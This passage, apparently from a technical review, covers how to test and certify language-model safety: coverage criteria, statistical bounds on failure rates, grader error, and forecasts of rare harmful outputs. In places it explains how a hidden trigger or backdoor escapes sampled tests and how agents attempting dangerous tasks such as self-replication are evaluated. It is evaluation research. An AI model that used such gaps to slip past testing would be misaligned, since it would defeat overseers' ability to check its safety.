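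The largest of these studies examined robustness, a network's ability to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image networks, attacked each in three ways, and retrained it separately on each set of successful attacks, which gave 100 networks including the originals. They compared eight coverage criteria with measures of robustness using Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

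Networks with higher neuron coverage were slightly less robust on one measure, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the rankings by coverage and by robustness agree on about 35% of pairs of networks, compared with 50% if they were unrelated. The other robustness measure had no significant correlation with coverage. Only strong activation coverage had a positive correlation, which was weak and appeared in just one of the two image collections.

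This comparison is weaker evidence against coverage than it first appears, because Dong and colleagues ran the same test suite on every network. They tested whether networks in which that suite activated more neurons were more robust, whereas a tester usually has one network and wants to know which of two suites is better. Their retraining results are closer to practice. Adding attacks that raised coverage more did not generally lead to a larger gain in robustness. In ordinary software, a programmer can repair the specific bug that a test exposes, but retraining changes the whole network and may not fix the fault.

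### Neuron coverage in language models

Several criteria are impractical for large language models because they need each neuron's range over the training data. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, calculated that storing a model's internal activity for 8,000 queries, or 0.0002% of the training data, took 5.2 terabytes, about 650 megabytes per query. They kept five criteria, including neuron coverage, top-k coverage and layer covariance computed without the training data, and rejected k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage.

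Zhou and colleagues studied jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. In a preliminary experiment, they gave Llama-2-7b-chat 200 queries of each of four kinds: ordinary questions, paraphrases of those questions, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and jailbreaks based on such requests. They grouped the queries automatically by the model's internal activity. In an early layer, the harmful requests and the jailbreaks fell into the same group, but by the last layer they had separated. The ordinary questions and their paraphrases stayed together throughout.

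A detector based on these differences classified queries as ordinary or jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 93.61%, and could do so from the first token of the model's reply. Neuron activity therefore carries information about what kind of prompt a model has received. But a coverage criterion is supposed to measure whether a whole test suite is adequate. Classifying individual prompts does not establish this, because recognising known attacks does not show how many unknown ones remain.

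Ren and colleagues tested suites directly, applying seven coverage criteria to several transformer models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They fine-tuned the models on specific tasks, whose training sets are far smaller than a general-purpose model's, so they could practically include the criteria that need activation ranges recorded on the training data.

Their main experiment separated the effects of errors and novelty on coverage. For classification tasks, they started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. Small changes such as misspellings left the model's answer unchanged in one copy and made it wrong in the other. If coverage responds to errors, adding the copies that caused wrong answers should raise it much more than adding the others.

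Across the 33 combinations of model type and criterion that Ren and colleagues tabulate, harmless copies raised coverage by an average of about 4.6 percentage points and erroneous copies by about 4.8. The paper reports the difference as 0.32 points in its abstract and also as 0.28 in its results section. By any of these figures, nearly all the extra coverage came from adding new texts, whether or not the model got them wrong.

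Some of the small differences were still statistically reliable. The clearest was for neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 in decoder-only models, the type behind most chatbots, where harmless copies added 1.9 points and erroneous copies added 4.1. Adding tests often lowered the layer covariance score, because a new text close to the average reduces the overall variation.

Ren and colleagues may have missed some effects because they averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text. A neuron that produces 50 on one token and zero on the other 127 has an average of 0.39, below a threshold of 0.5. In a long prompt, a strong response to one unusual phrase would almost disappear from the average. Most of their inputs were also short, with a limit of 128 or 256 tokens, so the results don't show how the criteria behave on contexts of a million tokens.

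### Ranking suites and guiding a search

Neuron coverage did much better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared a varied suite with two repetitive ones, both made up of the same few texts and many small variations on them. One repetitive suite was the same size as the varied suite, and the other was larger. A useful criterion should rank the varied suite first, the larger repetitive one second and the smaller repetitive one last. The criteria produced this order in 26 of 33 cases on classification tasks and 18 of 22 on text-generation tasks. For Llama-2, boundary coverage of the three suites, in that order, was 45.0%, 36.2% and 26.3%.

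Coverage scores also depended on the mix of categories. With 2,500 texts from one category, boundary coverage for Llama-2 was 31.3%. Adding 2,500 more from the same category raised it to only 32.7%, while using 2,500 from each of two categories gave 45.0%. Coverage followed this expected order in 30 of 33 cases. A developer who can grade only a few thousand outputs could use such a score to avoid near-duplicates, although simpler measures of how much the texts differ might work as well.

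Coverage can also guide a search for failures. Ren and colleagues started with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 altered versions, either by changing texts at random or by continuing to alter those that had increased coverage:

| Search method | Failures among 10,000 texts | Gain over random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 | |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 points |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 | 2.26 points |
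| Guided by strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 2.12 points |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 | 4.56 points |

The results in the table support the gain of 4.56 points reported in the paper's abstract, but not the 3.35 given in the introduction. The combined method found 29% more failures than random changes, which is a useful improvement. Neuron coverage alone found only 15 more failures than random changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

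The combined method took about 265 seconds on classification tasks and more than two hours on writing tasks. Ren and colleagues give no time for the random search, so it is unclear how many more failures it would have found if it had run for as long. These searches can help a developer find failures to fix, but the share of failures among deliberately altered texts is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

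### Counting concepts in place of neurons

Most neurons in a language model have little to do with any particular risk. A test suite of varied recipes may activate many neurons without testing whether the model refuses harmful requests. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, therefore want a criterion for safety tests whose score doesn't increase when a suite adds harmless prompts or rewordings of a harmful request it already includes, but does increase when it adds effective jailbreaks.

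RACC starts with a small calibration set of harmful prompts. The tester records the model's activity on them in one layer, as a list of numbers h(x) for each prompt x, and subtracts the average list, μ₀. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the directions v₁ to vₙ in which the lists vary most. The score of a new prompt on direction j is

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ₀)

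where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Wei and colleagues treat each direction as a safety concept. Six criteria then measure how well the suite's scores cover single concepts and combinations of them.

According to Wei and colleagues, RACC gives higher scores to effective jailbreak suites and is insensitive to redundant or invalid prompts, while neuron-level criteria do not distinguish between them. The items RACC counts therefore suit the purpose of the test better. RACC also reduces thousands of numbers per prompt to a short list, which makes it practical for large models.

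But the calibration set determines what counts as a concept. If it contains nothing about fraud against elderly people, for example, there may be no direction that represents such fraud, and a suite could score highly without testing for it. The directions also describe differences among the calibration prompts, which may not match categories that a person would recognise. Wei and colleagues examine how sensitive the scores are to the calibration set, but neither a calibration set nor a hand-written list of categories can include harms that nobody has thought of.

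Sparse autoencoders can find concepts without starting from a list of harms. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers can often give a feature a plausible label, such as "legal language" or "Python errors", by looking at the texts that activate it. Feature coverage is the share of the dictionary that a test suite activates. A tester could look up the inactive features and write prompts to activate them, which is much harder with unlabelled neurons.

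However, the dictionary is a variable and incomplete inventory of what the model knows. The researcher chooses its size, and a larger dictionary may split one feature into several, which changes the coverage percentage even if the model and the suite stay the same. Two autoencoders trained on the same activity from different random starting points can learn partly different features. The rebuilt activity is approximate, so a fault could depend on the part that the dictionary leaves out. A label that fits a feature's strongest examples may not fit weaker ones, so a suite that activates a feature called "medical dosage" may not contain a question about doses.

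### From a coverage percentage to a failure rate

None of these studies derives a failure rate from a coverage percentage, and no theorem could do so without a further assumption. The leap-year program that looks up its answers in a list shows why. Testing it on 2024 covers all its code, and the test passes if that entry is right, but any number of the other 9,998 entries could be wrong. If every year is equally likely, full coverage and a passing test are therefore compatible with any failure rate from zero to 99.99%.

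Neuron coverage has the same limitation, because it is calculated from the model and the test inputs, without the correct answers. Suppose a shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, but its customer-service model keeps quoting 30. Coverage stays the same because neither the model nor the test inputs have changed, but every answer about the refund period is now wrong. If the test suite has no questions about refunds, it still passes.

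A tester can bound the failure rate by assuming that every failing input uses at least one item that no passing test has used. The failure rate is then at most the probability that an input from the deployment distribution uses one of these uncovered items. The tester needs to know that probability to calculate the bound, and the coverage percentage does not determine it. A suite might cover 99% of the items while half of all requests use one of the rest, or cover only 50% while one request in a million uses any of the others.

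The assumption appears to be false for neuron coverage, where it implies that a model cannot fail once passing tests have activated every neuron. Sekhon found many more failing inputs for LeNet-1 after reaching 100% coverage. Sekhon identified failures by comparing networks and warns that this method sometimes mislabels inputs, but the assumption could hold only if all of these inputs were mislabeled. Dong and colleagues also cite research that found failing inputs spread throughout the regions that coverage criteria define.

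Tests could support a stronger claim if they covered a much finer list, such as every pattern of active and inactive neurons. In networks whose neurons pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, all inputs that produce the same pattern go through the same linear calculation. *testing DNN*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Liverpool, compares each pattern to one path through an ordinary program and notes that covering every pattern would amount to formal verification. But there can be more than 2^10,000 patterns.

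One passing test per pattern would still not be enough, because a linear calculation can give the right answer for one input and the wrong answer for another. The tester would have to prove that the network is right for every input with that pattern. In transformers, the calculation is generally not even linear within a pattern, because self-attention multiplies values that depend on the input by one another.

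## Random sampling from a stated distribution of inputs

A tester can also estimate how often a model fails, without covering a list of items, by drawing inputs at random from a stated distribution and counting the failures. In opinion polling, a random sample of 1,000 voters is about as precise in Belgium as in India, because the margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the size of the population. A random sample of inputs can similarly bound a model's average failure rate whether the input space contains 9,999 years or 10^5,000,000 texts.

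### Why the size of the input space does not matter

Let p be the failure rate on a distribution D, and suppose the tester draws n inputs from D independently. Each test fails with probability p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. For a given p and n, this probability does not depend on the number of possible inputs or the number of dimensions in which they vary. The leap-year program, with its failure rate of 0.75%, would pass all 400 of 400 random tests only about 5% of the time.

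A clean record is therefore evidence against high failure rates. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which n passes in a row would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. For 99% confidence it becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, the method gives a bound below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is. This is a property of the method and does not mean that a particular model has a 95% probability of meeting its bound.

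If some tests fail, the tester can use an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Let p̂ be the share of tests that fail. For any margin ε,

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The proof uses the quantity exp(λn(p̂ − p)), where λ is a positive number chosen later. The chance that a positive quantity reaches a given level is at most its average divided by that level. Because the tests are independent, the average of exp(λn(p̂ − p)) is a product of n factors, one for each test. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) because a test result is always 0 or 1. The chance that p̂ exceeds p by at least ε is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). This bound is smallest when λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Including errors in the other direction doubles the bound.

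Hoeffding's bound requires 18,445 samples for a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, and a hundred times as many, about 1.84 million, for a margin of 0.001. The bound holds for any failure rate, so it is looser than necessary when failures are rare. After 3,000 tests without a failure, it puts the failure rate below about 2.5%, while the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 0.1%.

Neither bound assumes anything about how the program works, because the guarantee comes from the tester's random draw. A clean random sample shows that the program's errors probably make up a small share of the distribution, but the leap-year program could still be wrong about 2100. Similarly, a model with a hidden trigger will almost certainly pass if the trigger hardly ever occurs in D. The bound will still be true, but it does not apply to the inputs of an attacker who uses the trigger.

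The assumptions are that the inputs are drawn independently from D and that the grader is correct. They do not require D to resemble real use.

### Failed tests and repairs

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes how engineers applied the zero-failure bound to software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when its sensors report danger. The utility company wanted to show that the software failed on at most one in 1,000 such occasions. The target was modest because the reactor had other protection, including a simple secondary system without software. A simulator could generate realistic emergencies, and the parties agreed that testers could judge each response correctly. Under those conditions, 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure give 99% confidence that the software meets the target.

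With one failure, the tester needs 6,636 emergencies in total for the same bound. But a regulator would not license a reactor with a known fault, so the developers have to repair the software and test again. They can't repeat the 4,603 tests until a version passes. A program with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each occasion has a 1% chance of passing each round of tests, so it has an even chance of passing at least once in 69 rounds, even without repairs.

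Littlewood and Wright propose a rule that uses the results from before a failure to set how many more tests the repaired program must pass. It must pass another 5,635 tests if the first failure came on test 1,000, but only 2,033 if it came on the last test. The rule does not assume that the repair made the program more reliable, but it does assume that the repair did not introduce a worse fault, which is a riskier assumption for a retrained neural network.

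A developer who tests each new version on a fresh random sample avoids that assumption, but each test is another chance for an unsafe version to pass. If 20 versions all have failure rates just above the limit, the probability that at least one passes a test at 95% confidence is about 64%. The developer can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% error probability among the versions. The same correction works when testing several categories. To bound the failure rate in each of 100 categories with 95% confidence overall, the tester uses 7.6/n instead of 3/n, where n is the number of tests in each category and none of them failed.

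Operators may care more about how long a system will keep working than about its failure rate. Littlewood and Wright show how to calculate this, starting from the assumption that every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n clean tests, the probability that the next m will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A system that has passed 3,000 tests has about an even chance of passing another 3,000. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had made this argument in 1993 about systems that must almost never fail. For even odds of a long failure-free run, testers must first observe one about as long. For a 99% chance, they must observe one about 99 times as long as the run they want to predict.

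### How many failures a small rate allows

A model that passes 3,000 random tests could still have a failure rate of 0.1%. At a billion requests a day, that would be a million failures.

A billion requests is a realistic volume. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary, reports that users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or 29,000 a second. The total has probably grown since. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI passed a billion by July 2026. Individual users also send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

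Software built on a model also sends it requests. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that developers were sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's programming interface in October 2026, up 40% in three months. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day. If a typical request used 1,000 tokens, there would be 46 billion requests a day, and a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 46 million daily failures.

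If a system handles a billion requests a day, limiting the expected number of failures to one a day requires a failure rate of at most one in a billion. Supporting that bound at 95% confidence takes three billion tests with no failures.

### Why testing could not certify aircraft software

Running three billion tests would be infeasible for many older safety-critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10^-9. Its average time to failure must then be about 10^10 hours. A single test unit would take 1,141,550 years on average to fail, and running 10,000 units at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years. Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than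 ten units.

A single failure is also weak statistical evidence. Reaching 95% confidence would take three times as long by the zero-failure formula, or about 3.4 million years of failure-free operation on one unit.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could save time by repairing each bug they find and projecting the improvement forward. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the same trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

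The time depends heavily on how many inputs the system receives. A flight-control computer that reads its sensors ten times a second processes 360,000 inputs in ten hours, so the failure rate per input must be below about 2.8 × 10^-15. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to reach the first failure if each test took a tenth of a second:

| Inputs the system receives in use | Expected test time |
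|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They concluded that testers could establish extreme reliability for a very slow system if its tests ran very quickly. They thought this was of little help because slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone has to judge whether each answer is right.

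### What three billion tests of a language model cost

Language models are much easier to test quickly than flight-control computers. Prompts do not depend on one another, so a developer can run thousands of copies of the model at once. A customer limited to OpenAI's highest listed rate of 250 requests a second could finish three billion tests in 139 days. In mid-2025, ChatGPT handled that many messages about every 29 hours.

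The price has also fallen quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, with OpenAI's o3 model cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. Three billion questions would have cost $900 million at the first price and $1.2 million at the second.

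| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Cost at 0.04 cents each | Failures allowed per day at a billion requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $0.12 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $1.20 | 1 million |
| One in a million | 3 million | $1,200 | 1,000 |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | $1.2 million | 1 |

These costs apply to a cheap model answering short questions. The input alone for three billion prompts of 922,000 tokens each would cost about $54 billion at the standard price of GPT-6 Astra. A model that scores 75% gets a quarter of its answers wrong, so a long run without failures would only be possible if the test counted a much rarer kind of failure, such as giving instructions for making a weapon.

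One failure in a billion requests is also a far less strict target than Butler and Finelli's. Meeting their target for each input would take about 10^15 clean tests, which would cost over $400 billion even at 0.04 cents each. Running them at the rate ChatGPT handled messages in mid-2025 would take nearly 1,200 years.

### When the grader makes mistakes

A multiple-choice question has a known answer, so grading it costs almost nothing. With most chatbot requests, the grader may overlook a failure or flag a good reply. Let s be the grader's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it catches. The tester then observes failures at a rate of s × p, and a clean record of n tests bounds only that product:

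s × p ≤ 3/n, so p ≤ 3/(ns)

If the grader catches half of all failures, the bound on the failure rate is twice as high as with a perfect grader. If it catches 1%, three billion tests with no detected failures give no tighter a bound than 30 million with a perfect grader. If it never recognises a particular kind of failure, such as a subtle error in a Telugu legal document, no number of tests can bound how often that kind occurs.

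The tester also has to measure s. If a grader catches all of 29 known failures, the tester can be 95% confident that s is at least 90%, provided those 29 are a random sample of the model's real failures. Such a sample is hard to get when failures are rare. The tester can write bad replies instead, but the grader may catch those more easily than the model's own failures.

False alarms become a problem when there are many tests. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies would send three million of the three billion to human reviewers. At a minute each, the reviews would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work for one person. A second automatic grader could check the flagged replies first, but if it caught only 90% of the real failures among them, the whole process would catch 10% fewer failures.

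If nobody reviews the flagged replies, the extra tests achieve very little. A perfect model with a grader that raises 0.1% false alarms produces the same results as a model that fails 0.1% of the time with a perfect grader. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs to know the false-alarm rate from another source. To support a claim about one failure in a billion, the tester would need to know that rate to within about one in a billion.

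A language model grader is cheaper than human graders but still adds to the cost. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used about 900 tokens to produce each reply and another 900 to grade it.

Broadwater's results also show how much a model's estimated failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. On the same 90 prompts about safety and security, the estimated rate for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, was 1.3% if only harmful replies counted. It rose to 7.8% if gibberish and any other replies that were not refusals but should have been also counted. For Gemma 3N, a small open model from Google, the rates were 5.4% and 19.5%. Gemma's rate was therefore about four times GPT-OSS's under the narrow definition and two and a half times under the broad one. It was 11 times GPT-OSS's when the broad definition was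 used without gibberish.

### Repeated runs and related tests

Because a language model's output depends partly on chance, a tester may run the same prompt many times. Broadwater compared three runs per prompt with 100 on GPT-4o and three small open models. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower after 100 runs. This is expected because a prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing all three runs but a 0.6% chance of passing all 100.

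Running the same prompt many times is useful if that prompt matters, for example because a hospital sends the same instructions to the model thousands of times a day. A hundred runs without a failure put an upper bound of about 3% on that prompt's failure rate. They provide much less information about other prompts, so running 90 prompts 100 times each is not equivalent to making 9,000 independent draws.

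For m prompts with r runs each, the number of independent tests that would give an equally precise estimate of the average failure rate is about

m × r / (1 + (r − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. If ρ is zero, 90 prompts with 100 runs each count as 9,000 tests. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 178, and if every run of a prompt gives the same result, they count as only 90. A tester who wants to bound the overall failure rate should therefore spend each run on a fresh prompt. One run per prompt is enough for the bounds, because p then averages over both the choice of prompt and the model's own randomness.

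A claim about a model's failure rate should include the settings that control this randomness. One such setting is temperature, which determines how often the model selects less likely tokens. In Broadwater's main comparison, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 reduced GPT-OSS's failure rate from about 8% to 3%, while the other three models' rates changed little. Testers therefore cannot assume that a higher temperature will always produce more failures.

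Different prompts can also give related results. A developer might generate 3,000 prompts by putting different names into ten templates. If the names make no difference, the suite contains only ten distinct tests. Timing can have a similar effect. If a server fault makes a model fail every request on one day in 100, a tester who runs all 3,000 tests in one afternoon has a 99% chance of missing the fault, although the failure rate over the year is 1%. Sampling from more templates would help in the first case, and spreading the tests over many days would help in the second.

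Littlewood and Wright considered it reasonable to treat reactor emergencies as independent because they are usually far apart in time. Requests to a model, however, arrive constantly, and Broadwater warns that temporary problems in the service could make repeated outputs resemble each other. Correlation does not change the expected number of failures, which is the failure rate times the number of requests, but it can concentrate them in time. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million might mean about 1,000 failures every day, or none for most of the year and hundreds of thousands in a single day.

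### Certificates for whole conversations

Failures can also depend on the course of a conversation. The zero-failure bound still applies if the tester samples whole conversations, however many are possible. If 3,000 randomly drawn conversations contain no failures, the rate of failing conversations is at most about 0.1% at 95% confidence. Each conversation counts as one test, so the messages within it need not be independent.

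*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent methods for certifying, with a given level of confidence, that a risk is below a given limit. One, from Wang et al. (not the team that compared benchmarks with occupations), starts with a graph of possible queries. The tester specifies how likely each query is to follow another, samples conversations as paths through the graph, and counts how many lead to a catastrophic reply. A binomial calculation then bounds the probability that a conversation sampled from that graph leads to a catastrophic reply.

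Liu et al. combine bounds on individual turns into a bound on the whole conversation. If the model has at least a 99.9% chance of replying safely whenever the conversation has been safe so far, it has at least a 99.0% chance of getting through ten turns safely and at least a 36.8% chance of getting through 1,000. The 99.9% bound must hold for every safe state the conversation can reach, which is much harder to establish than an average of 99.9% over sampled turns. Davidov et al. instead predict how many replies a model will produce before its first unsafe one.

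### One clean record, 169 attempts or ten

For an AI agent, the risk also depends on how many attempts it gets and what it loses when an attempt fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers. The tester hopes the agent will fail. Complete successes are usually rare, so testers divide the task into milestones, prepare a starting point before each one, and run the agent a few times from there. If the agent passes no milestones, the result is a "clean sheet".

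Their example uses a record that Phuong et al. published in 2024. Two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, each attempted a task with four milestones. Both failed all ten unguided runs at each milestone, or 40 runs per model. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent with this record could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence:

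| What happens after a failure | Attempts covered |
|---|---|
| The agent returns to the beginning | 169, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof |
| The agent keeps all its progress | 10 |

An attempt here means one try at one milestone. Forty failures in a row do not rule out an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone, because an agent with that chance would still fail 40 times in a row 2.5% of the time. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of 0.088^4, or about 0.006%. In B attempts, such a run can end at any attempt from the fourth to the last, which gives B − 3 possible endings. The chance of at least one such run is therefore at most (B − 3) × 0.006%, which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts.

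If the agent keeps its progress, it needs four successes in total, even with failures in between. At a success rate of 8.8% per attempt, its chance of getting four is about 0.8% after ten attempts, just over 1% after 11, and more than 99.9% after 169. An agent that can save its work between attempts is therefore much harder to certify than one that must start again, even if both have the same test record.

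The gap grows with the number of attempts. To certify a risk of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, the smallest certificate in the paper requires about 1,200 clean runs if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if they erase none. Tasks whose checkpoints save only some progress require a number between these two.

The calculation assumes that, at every point in deployment, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than it was from the prepared starting point. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption. Testing cannot verify this assumption, which could be false if an agent learns from its failures or reaches a milestone in a better position than the one the testers prepared. The calculation also assumes that no shortcut lets the agent skip a milestone.

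Shared causes can make the risk much higher than multiplying milestone success rates would suggest. Suppose an agent has an 8.8% chance of finding a method that works for the entire task, and otherwise fails every milestone. Separate tests of the four milestones would each show an 8.8% success rate, and multiplying those rates would give a 0.006% chance of completing the task. The actual chance is 8.8%, nearly 1,500 times higher. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite Højmark et al. (2024), who found that estimates from separate milestones sometimes understated how often agents completed whole tasks.

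## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

If 900 random prompts produce no failures, the 3/n bound on the failure rate still allows about 300 failures among the next 90,000 prompts. But some of the 900 prompts may have come much closer to failing than others, and some kinds of behaviour may have appeared only once. Researchers use this information to estimate rates far lower than the tests could measure directly.

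Estimates of rare failures mean different things depending on whether a method samples inputs or outputs. Some methods draw random inputs and always take the model's most likely output, so they estimate how common failing inputs are. Others fix one prompt and sample many outputs, so they estimate how often that prompt leads to a failure.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, combine both kinds of chance. They start from a prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that an output sampled for that prompt shows a given behaviour. Two prompts that both led to a refusal may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a trillion. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, a tester can calculate this probability by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the sentence's tokens,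 even if the model has never produced the sentence in a test.

Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. To forecast the highest one among n prompts from a smaller sample of m, the tester takes these steps:

1. Draw m prompts and find the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
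4. Set S(ψ) to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern.

With this pattern, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-8 and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. It would shrink to 4.5 for 10,000 prompts and about 3.4 for 100,000, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 2,400.

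In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, all asking how to make it. Jones and colleagues calculated how likely each prompt was to make two Claude models from 2024, and their base versions, answer with a specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% underestimated the risk. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time.

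The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average, or about 3,000-fold. Many of these errors may involve probabilities too small to matter, since the average absolute error was under 0.02. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only about 1.5-fold in that experiment.

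The forecasts can also show how small risks add up across many prompts. If 500,000 prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 39%.

Instead of covering the input space, this method assumes that the unseen tail continues the line through the ten highest scores, and a hidden trigger breaks that assumption. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a trigger that makes the model comply every time. A sample of 900 prompts has a 98% chance of containing no trigger, in which case the ten highest scores can't be used to detect it. A sample of 90,000 prompts has an 83% chance of containing at least one.

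Jones and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution. Their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, but forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests would require a millionfold extrapolation.

### Sampling where failures are more common

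Importance sampling means drawing inputs from a distribution in which failures are more common, then correcting for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the original distribution and q(x) its probability in the new one. As before, F(x) is 1 if x fails and 0 otherwise. Then

failure rate = sum of p(x) × F(x) = sum of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x)

The last expression is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x) over inputs drawn from q. A tester can therefore sample from q, weight each failure by p(x)/q(x), and average over all the samples. The identity is exact if q can produce every failing input.

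For the faulty leap-year program, a tester who suspects century years could spend half the draws on the 99 century years and half on the rest. About 38% of draws would then fail. This raises each century year's chance of being drawn from 1 in 9,999 to 1 in 198, so each failure has a weight of 198/9,999, or about 0.02. Multiplying 38% by this weight gives the true failure rate of 0.75%. Ten of these draws would almost certainly include a failure, compared with a 7% chance for ten ordinary random draws.

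Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on three very small language models. The inputs were strings of 21 to 34 random tokens, such as English words or fragments of Python code. Each model always gave its most likely next token, so only the inputs were random. The rare event was the model giving one particular target token.

The researchers estimated the true probabilities by running 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs for each model and type of input. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method then had a budget of 2^16 (65,536) model calls. With that budget, plain sampling would produce even the most common target less than once on average. The rarest targets appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs, so their reference probabilities are rough.

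Wu and Hilton built q in two ways. The first raises the probability of tokens that push the model towards the target, treating each position in the prompt separately. The second takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring prompts that bring the model closer to the target. The walk can find tokens that matter only in combination, and it did better on the larger models.

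Both rely on the search finding inputs that produce the rare output, and if it finds none, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to be infeasible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability, about 2^-256.

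### Extrapolating from internal activity

Activation extrapolation is meant to estimate the probability of a failure without finding any input that causes it. Wu and Hilton's main version runs the model on n random inputs and records the last list of numbers it calculates before scoring the possible next tokens. The method splits each list into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies along a direction that favours the target token. It then combines every first part with every second part to make n² artificial lists, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs. The estimate is the share of these lists that would produce the target token.

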